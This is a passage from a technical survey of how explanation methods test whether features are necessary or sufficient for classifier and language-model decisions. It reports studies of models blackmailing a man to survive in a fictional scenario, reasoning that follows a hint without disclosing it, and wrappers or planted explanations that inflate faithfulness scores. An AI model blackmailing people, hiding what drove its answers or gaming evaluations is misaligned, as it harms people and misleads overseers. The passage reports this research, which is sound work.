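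They used these scores to check the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. In the German credit data, necessity was never above 50 percent for any of the top three features and was often below 30 percent. Changing the features outside the top three nearly always produced counterfactuals. When a top feature was fixed, the search could nearly always still change the decision, so sufficiency was close to zero. In data from the lender LendingClub, the dominant feature was the grade that the lender assigns to each loan, but even its sufficiency was below 20 percent.

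Mothilal and Tan conclude that the most important features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. The necessity comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against the 17 outside the top three. The sufficiency score is also much stricter than a factual test with random replacements, which measures how often the decision stays the same. The sufficiency score is based on a search for changes that overturn the decision, so a low score shows that such changes exist but doesn't show that they are common. A weak search can also raise the score. On LendingClub, Wachter and colleagues' method often failed to find several different counterfactuals, which made features look more sufficient than they did with DiCE.

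Another way to rank features is by how often counterfactuals change them. Consider a rule that returns yes when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and a case where both inputs equal 1. LIME and SHAP rate $x_1$ much higher because of its larger weight. But reducing either $x_1$ to 0.88 or $x_2$ to 0.49 changes the decision, so a counterfactual ranking gives credit to both. In the German credit data, the two features that DiCE changed most, for 98 percent of the applicants tested, were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking.

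The rankings differed even more for a network that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. DiCE's counterfactuals gave the most importance to triage measurements, LIME to the patient's complaints, and SHAP to demographic features such as race and gender. Someone who used only LIME might conclude that the network hardly relies on demographics. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature also produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing either of its top two. For about a quarter of patients, that third feature was the severity level the triage nurse assigned.

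### Reasons in the case and changes to it

Much of this disagreement comes from using "counterfactual" for different things. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* separates two forms. A necessary reason is something present in the case, as in "if the temperature had not been hot, the decision would have been different". A sufficient reason is a set of new values, as in "if the temperature had been mild, the decision would have been different". The term "sufficient reason" is confusing here because it refers to what is enough to change the decision, whereas a sufficient set is enough to keep it.

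The paper's example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the beach whenever it is hot. It chooses the mountains if it is mild and the friend likes climbing, or freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. The forms differ in how much they guarantee:

| Type | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
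| Global necessary reason | No case without these values gets the decision | "Hot", for the beach |
| Local necessary reason | Replacing all these values, with any others, changes this decision | "Mild", for a climber sent to the mountains |
| Global sufficient reason | No case with these values gets the decision | "Hot", against the mountains |
| Local sufficient reason, strict | The same, using only values new to this case | "Reading", against the mountains for a climber on a mild day |
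| Local sufficient reason, weak | Putting these new values into this case changes the decision | "Freezing", for the same climber |

"Freezing" is only a weak reason because the classifier would still choose the mountains for a skier in freezing weather. Nearly all existing methods, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, return weak reasons like this.

The paper lists nine desirable properties of an explanation method and proves that no method can have certain combinations of them. For example, no method can always give an answer, take that answer from the case itself and guarantee that any replacement for that answer will change the decision. Suppose a friend likes reading and the day is freezing. The classifier outputs the cinema, and it would still do so if the day were mild, if the friend preferred climbing, or if the day were mild and the friend preferred skiing. So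 no part of the case is a necessary reason. But there are weak sufficient reasons, such as "hot" and "skiing", and every decision has at least one.

Necessary reasons are short, since "not hot" covers both mild and freezing weather. The paper argues that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, based on earlier findings that people prefer concise explanations, but it does not test this claim. If every input has only two possible values, a local necessary reason and a weak sufficient reason always come in pairs, because each input can change in only one way. The difference between them matters for inputs such as income or a pixel's brightness, where one new value may change the decision and another may not.

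## Applying both tests to text and language models

Removing an input is harder with text than with tables or images because the meaning of each word depends on the words around it. Deleting "hate" from "I hate women" leaves a fragment unlike the complete sentences a classifier was trained on. The hidden-word marker described earlier keeps the word's place, but only some classifiers have one. Filling the gap with a likely word can bring back the original, as with the redrawn smiles. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) that the language model BERT guesses a hidden word correctly about half the time. When it does, the word looks unimportant even if the classifier depends on it.

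Meaning can also be spread over many words. If a review condemns a film in ten different phrases, the decision is probably overdetermined.

### Identity terms in hate-speech classifiers

Balkır and colleagues scored individual words by both tests. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, since merely mentioning women is harmless. Their definitions follow those of LEWIS:

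$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big) \qquad S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

Here $c$ is a text similar to the one under study, $a$ is the word at position $i$, $a'$ is a replacement, $y$ is the original decision and $y'$ is the other one. Necessity is the chance that replacing the word changes the decision, and sufficiency is the chance that inserting it produces the decision. Estimating these directly for every word would take too many runs, so the researchers use a simpler procedure that is closer to the two tests:

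1. Hide a random group of words. For necessity the group includes the word under study, and for sufficiency it leaves that word out.
2. Have a language model fill each gap with a phrase of one to seven tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. Run the classifier on the new text. Necessity is the weighted share of texts whose decision changes, and sufficiency is the weighted share whose decision stays the same.

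If $k$ of the $n$ words changed, a text counts $1/k$ towards necessity and $1/(n-k)$ towards sufficiency, which divides the credit among the changed words and the kept words respectively. A text that keeps only "women" from the original therefore counts the most in testing whether "women" is sufficient.

The language model was a version of GPT-2 that the researchers trained on 130,430 neutral posts and comments. If they had included hateful ones, the model might have completed a sentence about women with an insult. The classifier would then have been right to flag the sentence, and "women" would have looked sufficient only because of the insult.

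They trained six classifiers on two collections of tweets and one of Reddit posts. For each collection, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other learned to detect abuse of any kind. They then scored the group's name in short hateful sentences about women or Muslims, with about 100 altered texts per word for each test. They also measured how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same group, such as "I love women":

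| Classifier | "Women": necessity | "Women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": necessity | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 1, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Twitter 1, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Twitter 2, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Twitter 2, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
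| Reddit, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The sufficiency of a group's name in hateful sentences was a good predictor of how often a classifier wrongly flagged harmless sentences about that group. For five of the six classifiers, "Muslims" was much more sufficient than "women", and the same five wrongly flagged far more harmless sentences about Muslims than about women. For example, in "These women disgust me so much", "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 for the first classifier. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20, and "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1.

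The researchers also expected that classifiers with low necessity scores would flag abuse that isn't aimed at a protected group. The classifier with the lowest necessity scores for both groups flagged 37 percent of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", and no other classifier flagged more than 14 percent. This evidence is weaker because the second Twitter hate classifier's necessity score for "women" was nearly as low, but it flagged only 2 percent of those complaints.

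A single importance score did not show these differences. SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same average weight in the two Twitter abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although one flagged 78 percent of harmless sentences about Muslims and the other flagged 22 percent. LIME gave the word a weight of about zero in a classifier that flagged 78 percent of such sentences.

Balkır and colleagues repeated the experiment with the hidden-word marker instead of new phrases. Sufficiency stayed within 0.01 of the original scores, but necessity fell, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19, possibly because a neutral phrase, as in "I hate surprises", adds evidence that the sentence is harmless, while the marker adds none. The overall pattern was the same, and using the marker was faster. The sentences were all short templates, so the study does not show how well the scores work on texts that make the same point several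 times.

### Edits written by language models

A language model can also produce a counterfactual explanation in fluent prose by rewriting a text to change the classifier's decision. *iFlip* (2026), a method that improves such edits through repeated feedback, uses three common measures of their quality: how often the decision changes, how similar in meaning the new text is to the original, and how fluent it is.

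The model that writes the edit can be the same one that made the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. For each text, it then wrote a small edit meant to reverse its own decision and classified the edited text.

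Larger models were much better at editing a text to reverse their own decision. On film reviews, 4 percent of the smallest Llama model's edits succeeded, compared with 89 percent of the largest model's. Across all settings, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Larger models also made more of their changes in passages that people had marked as evidence.

In one version, the researchers asked each model to list the words behind its decision and then change only those. The edits were usually smaller and matched the human evidence better. The paper reports that this version also lowered the success rate, but the rate was higher than with the plain request in 11 of 20 settings. Six of the nine drops came from the three largest Qwen models.

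A high success rate on such tasks is weak evidence that a model can identify what its own decisions depend on. Most people could turn a negative film review into a positive one, and any competent classifier would then change its decision.

### Whether models know what would change their decisions

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a harder test. They built three small tables covering every combination of a few features, such as age and education, and had seven language models make a yes-or-no prediction for every row. They could then look up the closest row with the opposite prediction, $x^*$, and compare it with the model's own suggestion, $x'$:

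$$\text{excess distance} = d(v, x') - d(v, x^*)$$

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the suggestions nearly always worked but changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its average excess distances on the three tables were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50, where a distance of 1 spans the whole table. When asked what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, o3 often proposed the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

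When the researchers asked the models for the smallest change that would work, most suggested changes were too small. On the income table, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and tables, only 15 percent of suggested changes were the smallest that would work, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any table.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the models' failures. Llama's predictions were stable, since 91 percent of its failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, because o3 could always pick the closest of four cases. In 30 reasoning texts from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt to predict the model's own decision. Telling the model to make that prediction raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so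 current models may do better.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found similar failures on school mathematics. They asked each model to revise a problem so that the model's own answer would change to a chosen number. In one case, Llama correctly answered 16 and was asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered the revised problem with 26. For most models, fewer than one in ten revisions gave the chosen number. Success on these problems rose considerably when the earlier conversation remained in the context, so a fair test needs a new conversation.

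Open-ended answers have no table of all possible cases. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead had an AI agent look for surprising behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. One model, Gemma 3, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

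The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. To test whether the improvement came from inside knowledge, the researchers trained two models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training therefore seems to teach facts about a model's behaviour that another model could learn equally well.

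Predicting a factor's influence is also different from mentioning it in an explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from near zero to over 0.66, but that the models still struggled to mention the influential factors when asked to explain a decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if reading it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, which is a less demanding standard than naming the exact edit. It argues that models' self-explanations are useful by that standard.

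### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In Bogdan, Macar and colleagues' *Thought Anchors* (2025), each sentence of the reasoning is an input and the final answer is the decision. The researchers measure a sentence's importance as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning just before sentence $s_i$. Have the model continue from there 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence $t_i$ and everything after it.
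2. Discard continuations in which $t_i$ means much the same as $s_i$.
3. Generate another 100 continuations that keep $s_i$, and compare the final answers.

The comparison uses the same kind of divergence as the earlier measure of missingness bias. If $A'$ is the answer without the sentence and $A$ the answer with it,

$$\text{importance}(s_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid t_i \not\approx s_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

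Suppose the model answers "19" in 40 percent of continuations without the sentence and in 80 percent with it, and answers "20" otherwise. The sentence's importance is $0.4 \ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 \ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 0.38. This is a counterfactual test with realistic replacements, except that later sentences can change too.

An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. This is closer to the factual test, since it shows whether the reasoning so far is enough to produce the answer. Bogdan and colleagues applied this method and resampling to 20 chains of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems. Calculations changed the forced answers most, but with resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered most. The researchers suggest that a plan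 often makes the later calculations almost inevitable.

In one problem, the model had to count the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence under resampling, but not when the model was forced to answer at that point, because it had not yet done the calculation.

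Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle overdetermination. A model can also rewrite a removed idea a few sentences later, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) keeps resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the reasoning. It studies a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair. Sentences about the model's own survival were easy to eliminate, and eliminating them hardly affected the decision (importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This is evidence that the written survival sentences don't cause the decision, but it does not rule out an influence that the model never writes down.

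They also found that the choice of replacement matters as much here as in a photograph. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on average. Sentences the model itself had generated at that point, with the same kind of meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

Another experiment resembles the factual test. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 chains of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint but kept the first part of the reasoning. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This increase was usually gradual, so the hint's influence was spread across the reasoning and no single sentence would reveal it.

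### Testing parts of the network

Researchers apply the same two tests to a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In activation patching, they run the network on an original input and a similar, altered input that gets a different decision, then copy some activations from one run into the other. Copying a component's original activations into the altered run tests whether they are enough to restore the original decision. Copying its altered activations into the original run tests whether the decision depends on that component.

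Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, did both with three models that judge whether an image and a question are safe together. In their dataset of 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs, each pair differs in one word or in part of the image. With a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, for example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe but "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. If $P_s$ and $P_u$ are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict in the two runs and $P$ is the probability after patching, the effect in each direction is

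$$R_{\text{safe into unsafe}} = \frac{P - P_u}{P_s - P_u} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{unsafe into safe}} = \frac{P_s - P}{P_s - P_u}$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that patching fully reproduced the other run's probability. In the early layers of each network, patching the changed word or image region had a large effect. In later layers that effect faded, and patching the last token of the input, from which the model produces its verdict, became effective instead. These are the first layers at which patching the last token had an average effect above 0.5:

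| Model | Number of layers | Safe into unsafe: text | Safe into unsafe: image | Unsafe into safe: text | Unsafe into safe: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 25 |

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues say that patching does not establish that the last token's activations are necessary for the verdict, despite the close agreement between directions. Copying unsafe activations into a safe run adds evidence of danger as well as removing evidence of safety, so it is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a plain removal. Joshi and colleagues likewise warn that changing a behaviour by intervening on one part of a network does not show that this part is the only mechanism behind it. The patching results also cover only pairs that a model judged correctly, 15 to 36 for each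 model and type of pair.

The activations at the last token predicted the model's decision better than the correct label. For the image pairs, a simple score computed from these activations at the layers in the table ranked inputs the model judged safe above those it judged unsafe in 94 to 99.5 percent of comparisons. With inputs grouped by their correct labels instead, the figure levelled off at 75 to 82 percent.

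## Checking that the inputs found are decisive

Many of the searches described so far can return a set that fails one of the tests, so an analyst needs to check the result. Checking one set with a fixed replacement value takes only two runs of the classifier. Researchers who compare explanation methods average the results over many cases, and different fields use different names for these averages.

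### The same two tests under other names

Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the classifier gives the original class in the full case. Let $p(S)$ be the probability when only the set $S$ remains, and $p(\bar S)$ the probability when $S$ is gone. The simplest measures are the success rates that Tan and colleagues call PS and PN. Research on graphs also uses two fidelity scores, which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) links to sufficiency and necessity. For one case they are

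$$Fid_- = p(v) - p(S) \qquad\qquad Fid_+ = p(v) - p(\bar S)$$

$Fid_-$ is low when the set alone nearly reproduces the original probability, and $Fid_+$ is high when removing the set lowers that probability a lot. ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses the same two differences under the names sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *BAGEL* (2022) applies the ERASER versions to graphs.

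For images, researchers often rank all $n$ inputs and restore or delete them one at a time. If $T_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked inputs, the average heights of the two resulting curves are

$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} p(T_k) \qquad\qquad \text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} p(\bar T_k)$$

| Measure | Usual field | Test behind it | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
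| PS | graphs | factual | high |
| $Fid_-$ | graphs | factual | low |
| ERASER sufficiency | text | factual | low |
| Insertion | images | factual | high |
| PN | graphs | counterfactual | high |
| $Fid_+$ | graphs | counterfactual | high |
| ERASER comprehensiveness | text | counterfactual | high |
| Deletion | images | counterfactual | low |

Papers use the same metric names for different measurements. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses "Fidelity+" for a curve that adds inputs and "Fidelity−" for one that removes them, which reverses the usual meaning. *GNNX-BENCH* reports "sufficiency" for counterfactual methods as the share of decisions that did not change, so a lower value is better. *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) measures sufficiency by copying one value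 into cases with the opposite decision and counting how many switch, which is closer to Pearl's PS than to the factual test. Readers therefore have to check the formulas before comparing figures from two papers.

The table below applies the measures to the earlier spam filter, which gives the full email, with "prize", "bank", "transfer" and "lunch", a spam probability of 0.85. The last column is the characterization score, a harmonic mean of $Fid_+$ and $1 - Fid_-$.

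| Set | $p(S)$ | $p(\bar S)$ | $Fid_-$ | $Fid_+$ | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| bank, transfer | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| prize, bank | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Only the last set is decisive, and it has by far the highest combined score. "Prize" scores zero although it is enough by itself for the decision. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the same can happen on graphs, where a minimal subgraph that identifies the class can have zero faithfulness if faithfulness is a harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. A zero can mean either that the set is worthless or that the decision is overdetermined, and distinguishing the two requires the separate sufficiency and necessity scores.

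For the ranking "prize", "bank", "transfer", "lunch", the insertion score is 0.69 and the deletion score is 0.38. Starting with "bank" and "transfer" gives a worse insertion score, 0.57, and a worse deletion score, 0.50. Each score is an average over sets of every size, so it measures the quality of a ranking rather than of any particular set.

The fidelity scores also do not measure whether the decision changes. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 gives a $Fid_+$ of 0.44 without changing the decision. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the decision but gives a $Fid_+$ of only 0.04.

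### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far ERASER's scores can depend on a model's behaviour on altered texts. A text cut down to its highlighted words looks quite unlike a complete one, and so does a text without those words. The researchers trained a language model to recognise which of these it was reading and which class the explanation supported. They then wrapped the original classifier in a program with three rules:

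1. If the text is complete, return the classifier's usual output.
2. If it contains only the highlighted words, give the predicted class a probability of 1.
3. If the highlighted words are missing, give that class a probability of 0.

On complete texts, the wrapped classifier makes the same predictions and gets the same explanations as the original, but its scores are higher. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 on film reviews, with the top 10 percent of words by attention weight as the explanation, and from 0.03 to 0.73 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, with Integrated Gradients. Sufficiency rose less, by an average of 0.05 on the reviews and 0.20 on the questions, partly because the original classifier was already confident on the highlighted words.

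Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of ERASER's sufficiency so that high values are good, then add the two scores. The probability for the full text cancels out:

$$\big[p(S) - p(v)\big] + \big[p(v) - p(\bar S)\big] = p(S) - p(\bar S)$$

The sum therefore cannot exceed 1. On film reviews, randomly highlighted words reached 0.77 with the wrapper, while LIME's words reached 0.37 without it.

Hase and colleagues' objection to black squares also applies here. The deletions change the output but reveal little about how the model handles real texts. The trick requires control of the classifier, so it is a serious problem when a company reports scores for its own model or when a benchmark compares different models. It is less of a threat when an independent analyst compares several explanation methods on one fixed classifier, although the classifier's accidental quirks on altered texts can still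 distort the results.

A proposed fix, EVAL-X, scores explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. It is meant for classifiers that first select some words and then decide from those words alone. Such a classifier can misuse the selection as a code for its decision, for example by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X was designed to detect such codes, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple ones that get the best possible scores.

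Graph networks that produce their own explanations have a similar weakness. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin et al., 2026) reports that such a network can be as accurate as possible while its explanations are unrelated to how it makes decisions. Most faithfulness measures can miss this. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, and they can also arise in ordinary training. The paper proposes a new measure that marks them as unfaithful in both cases.

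### Removing less of the graph

The fidelity scores for graphs suffer from the same gap between altered and real cases, especially when the factual test leaves only a few bonds of a molecule. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, reduce the gap by making smaller alterations. Their counterfactual score removes each link of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, and their factual score keeps each link outside it with probability $\alpha_2$:

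$$Fid_{\alpha_1,+} = p(v) - \mathbb{E}\big[p(v \text{ without a random part of } S)\big]$$

$$Fid_{\alpha_2,-} = p(v) - \mathbb{E}\big[p(S \text{ with a random part of } \bar S)\big]$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, these are the ordinary scores. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, nothing changes, so the scores are always zero. The researchers used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, which keeps most of the graph in place, and averaged the scores over 50 random samples.

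To test the scores, they started from the planted shape or chemical group and spoiled it step by step, dropping up to 90 percent of its links and adding up to 90 percent of the others. A good measure should get steadily worse as the explanation moves away from the correct one. These are some of the rank correlations between each score and that distance, for two designs of graph network called GCN and GIN:

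| Network and data | $Fid_+$ | Robust $Fid_+$ | $Fid_-$ | Robust $Fid_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal value | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| GCN, planted rings | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, molecules | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, molecules | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, planted grids | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The robust scores were almost perfect for seven of the eight combinations of network and data. In the eighth, GIN on planted grids, every fidelity score rated worse explanations as better. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalises poorly on that task, which would mean it did not rely on the grid. They also acknowledge that their scores do not solve the problem of size, since an explanation that includes the whole graph still gets an ideal result.

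Removing a tenth of a set also tests something different from removing all of it. Suppose a classifier follows the rule "a or b" or the rule "a and b", and outputs a probability of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The pair passes the counterfactual test under both rules, so its ordinary $Fid_+$ is 1. If each member disappears with probability 0.1, both disappear in only 1 percent of samples, and at least one does in 19 percent. The robust score is therefore 0.01 for "a or b" and 0.19 for "a and b". For overdetermined decisions, the repair makes the graphs more realistic but loses most of what the counterfactual test measures.

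### Rankings that change with the alteration

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that PS, PN and both kinds of fidelity score have the same general form. Each measures how much the output changes on average when someone alters either the explanation or everything outside it. The scores differ only in which alterations they allow and how they measure the change. The paper proves that these choices can change a score by as much as its scale allows.

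In one experiment, the researchers measured sufficiency for three networks that select part of a graph before classifying it. On graphs like the training data, LECI scored 81 out of 100, GSAT 78 and CIGA 65 when the alterations could swap the rest of the graph for parts of other graphs. When the alterations only deleted some links, GSAT came first with 84. On graphs unlike the training data, CIGA rose from last place to first, with 85, when swaps were allowed. Some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, but the ranking shifts so easily that it is hard to interpret without a description of the alterations.

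They also found that the usual necessity scores don't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant inputs. For example, a one-layer network that classifies the node at one end of a long chain can use only that node and its neighbour. An explanation with just the link between them is perfect, while one with the entire chain is almost all irrelevant. Both get the same score because removing the links in either explanation isolates the end node.

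In their repaired score, the researchers remove a fixed number of randomly chosen links from the explanation. If they remove one link, an explanation consisting of a single relevant link always loses it, while an explanation that also contains nine irrelevant links loses the relevant one only a tenth of the time. When the researchers enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 percent of links to the top 90 percent, the older robust score rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new one fell from 54 to 34. But the new score mixes necessity with size, and it heavily penalizes overdetermination. Under "a or b", removing only one of the pair never changes the decision, so the pair would score zero. Running the full counterfactual test and reporting the set's size alongside the result keeps necessity and size separate.

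A perfect score is not always a worthwhile goal either. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for networks whose internal summaries differ for any two different graphs, an explanation is strictly faithful only if it contains every part of the graph that can influence the output. Which parts can do so depends on the network's design, not on what it has learned. When the network classifies whole graphs, the explanation must include the whole graph. The proof counts any change in the probabilities, however small, so it does not cover tests that check only whether the decision changes.

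### Sets that differ from run to run

Searches that start from random numbers can give a different answer each time. *GNNX-BENCH* ran several methods three times on the same graph classifiers, took the top ten links each time, and divided the number of links that two runs shared by the number that appeared in either. These are the average overlaps across the three pairs of runs:

| Data | GNNExplainer | CF² | RCExplainer |
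|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic molecules | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Film collaborations | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Molecules active against HIV | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share about six links, and 0.18 means about three. Yet GNNExplainer's success on the factual test hardly varied between runs. According to the benchmark, several explanations of similar quality exist, and no single one can be the full account. The amount of overlap therefore doesn't prove that a search is good or bad. When a decision is overdetermined, a search may find a different correct set on each run, or it may return the same one of four sets every time and miss the others.

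In most cases, the overlap was even lower between networks of different designs. This is less of a fault, because two networks may rely on different evidence. The benchmark also included training new networks on the training graphs with the explanations removed. These networks could be about as accurate as the originals, which shows that the data contain other evidence for the class, but not that the original network used it.

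*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes a check for graph neural networks that explain their own decisions. The network receives its explanation as a new input and explains its decision again. On data with human annotations, the two explanations differ mainly in links that people had marked as unimportant, while the important links stay fairly stable. Links that appear in both explanations are therefore better supported than the rest.

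*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) describes a search that favors stability, fidelity and familiar patterns, with weights set by the user. Its explanations were more stable than a leading method's on two datasets. However, when a search selects for stability, stability is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is right.

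### Three standards for a correct explanation

All the measures so far concern the model's own behaviour. Researchers also compare explanations with causes they planted in the data, such as the houses attached to random graphs, and with annotations by people, such as the statements that programmers changed to repair a flaw. An explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another:

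| Standard | What agreement shows directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cause | The explanation found what determines the label | Whether the classifier relies on it too |
| Human annotation | The explanation matches what people consider relevant | Whether the classifier considers the same things |
| Model's behaviour | Keeping or removing the inputs has the expected effect on the decision | Whether the effect holds for other replacement values and other cases |

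Faithfulness concerns the last row, so *BAGEL* measures it separately from plausibility, its term for agreement with human reasoning. The matching rankings in Tan and colleagues' study are some evidence that the standards can agree.

An analyst can check whether a planted cause is a fair standard by running both tests on the planted part. If the classifier still classifies a "house" node correctly without the links of the house, the decision does not depend on the house, and a method that fails to find it may be right. The same check works for annotated words and statements.

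*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) compares eight explanation methods by using their explanations to guide the training of networks and measuring how well those networks handle unfamiliar kinds of graph. This rewards explanations that point to lasting patterns in the data, which is valuable for training but can penalise an accurate explanation of a classifier that relies on a coincidence.

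### Detectors that prefer the flawed version

In classifiers that look for security flaws, annotations and behaviour can diverge widely. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared detectors' outputs on real functions before and after programmers repaired them. A detector that recognises the flaw should give the earlier version a higher probability of being vulnerable. Four detectors built on language models for code did so in fewer than half of 564 pairs.

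In one example, programmers had added missing length checks to a function that reads ZIP files. The CodeBERT-based detector flagged the repaired version but not the flawed one. It also flagged the flawed version when the researchers inserted meaningless comments of the same length as the repair.

The detectors had learned that long functions are more often vulnerable. In the training data, 0.27 percent of the shortest functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38 percent of the longest. Repairs usually add code, and 475 of the 564 repaired versions were longer. To separate length from content, Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs in which the repair had lengthened the function and added unrelated comments to the flawed version. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the flawed version received the higher probability:

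| Detector | All 564 pairs | The 133 pairs, unaltered | Padded to equal length | Padded until longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 41.9 | 12 | 83 | 91 |
| UniXcoder | 42.7 | 28 | 49 | 59 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 45.6 | 22 | 56 | 70 |
| CodeT5 | 42.3 | 19 | 77 | 89 |

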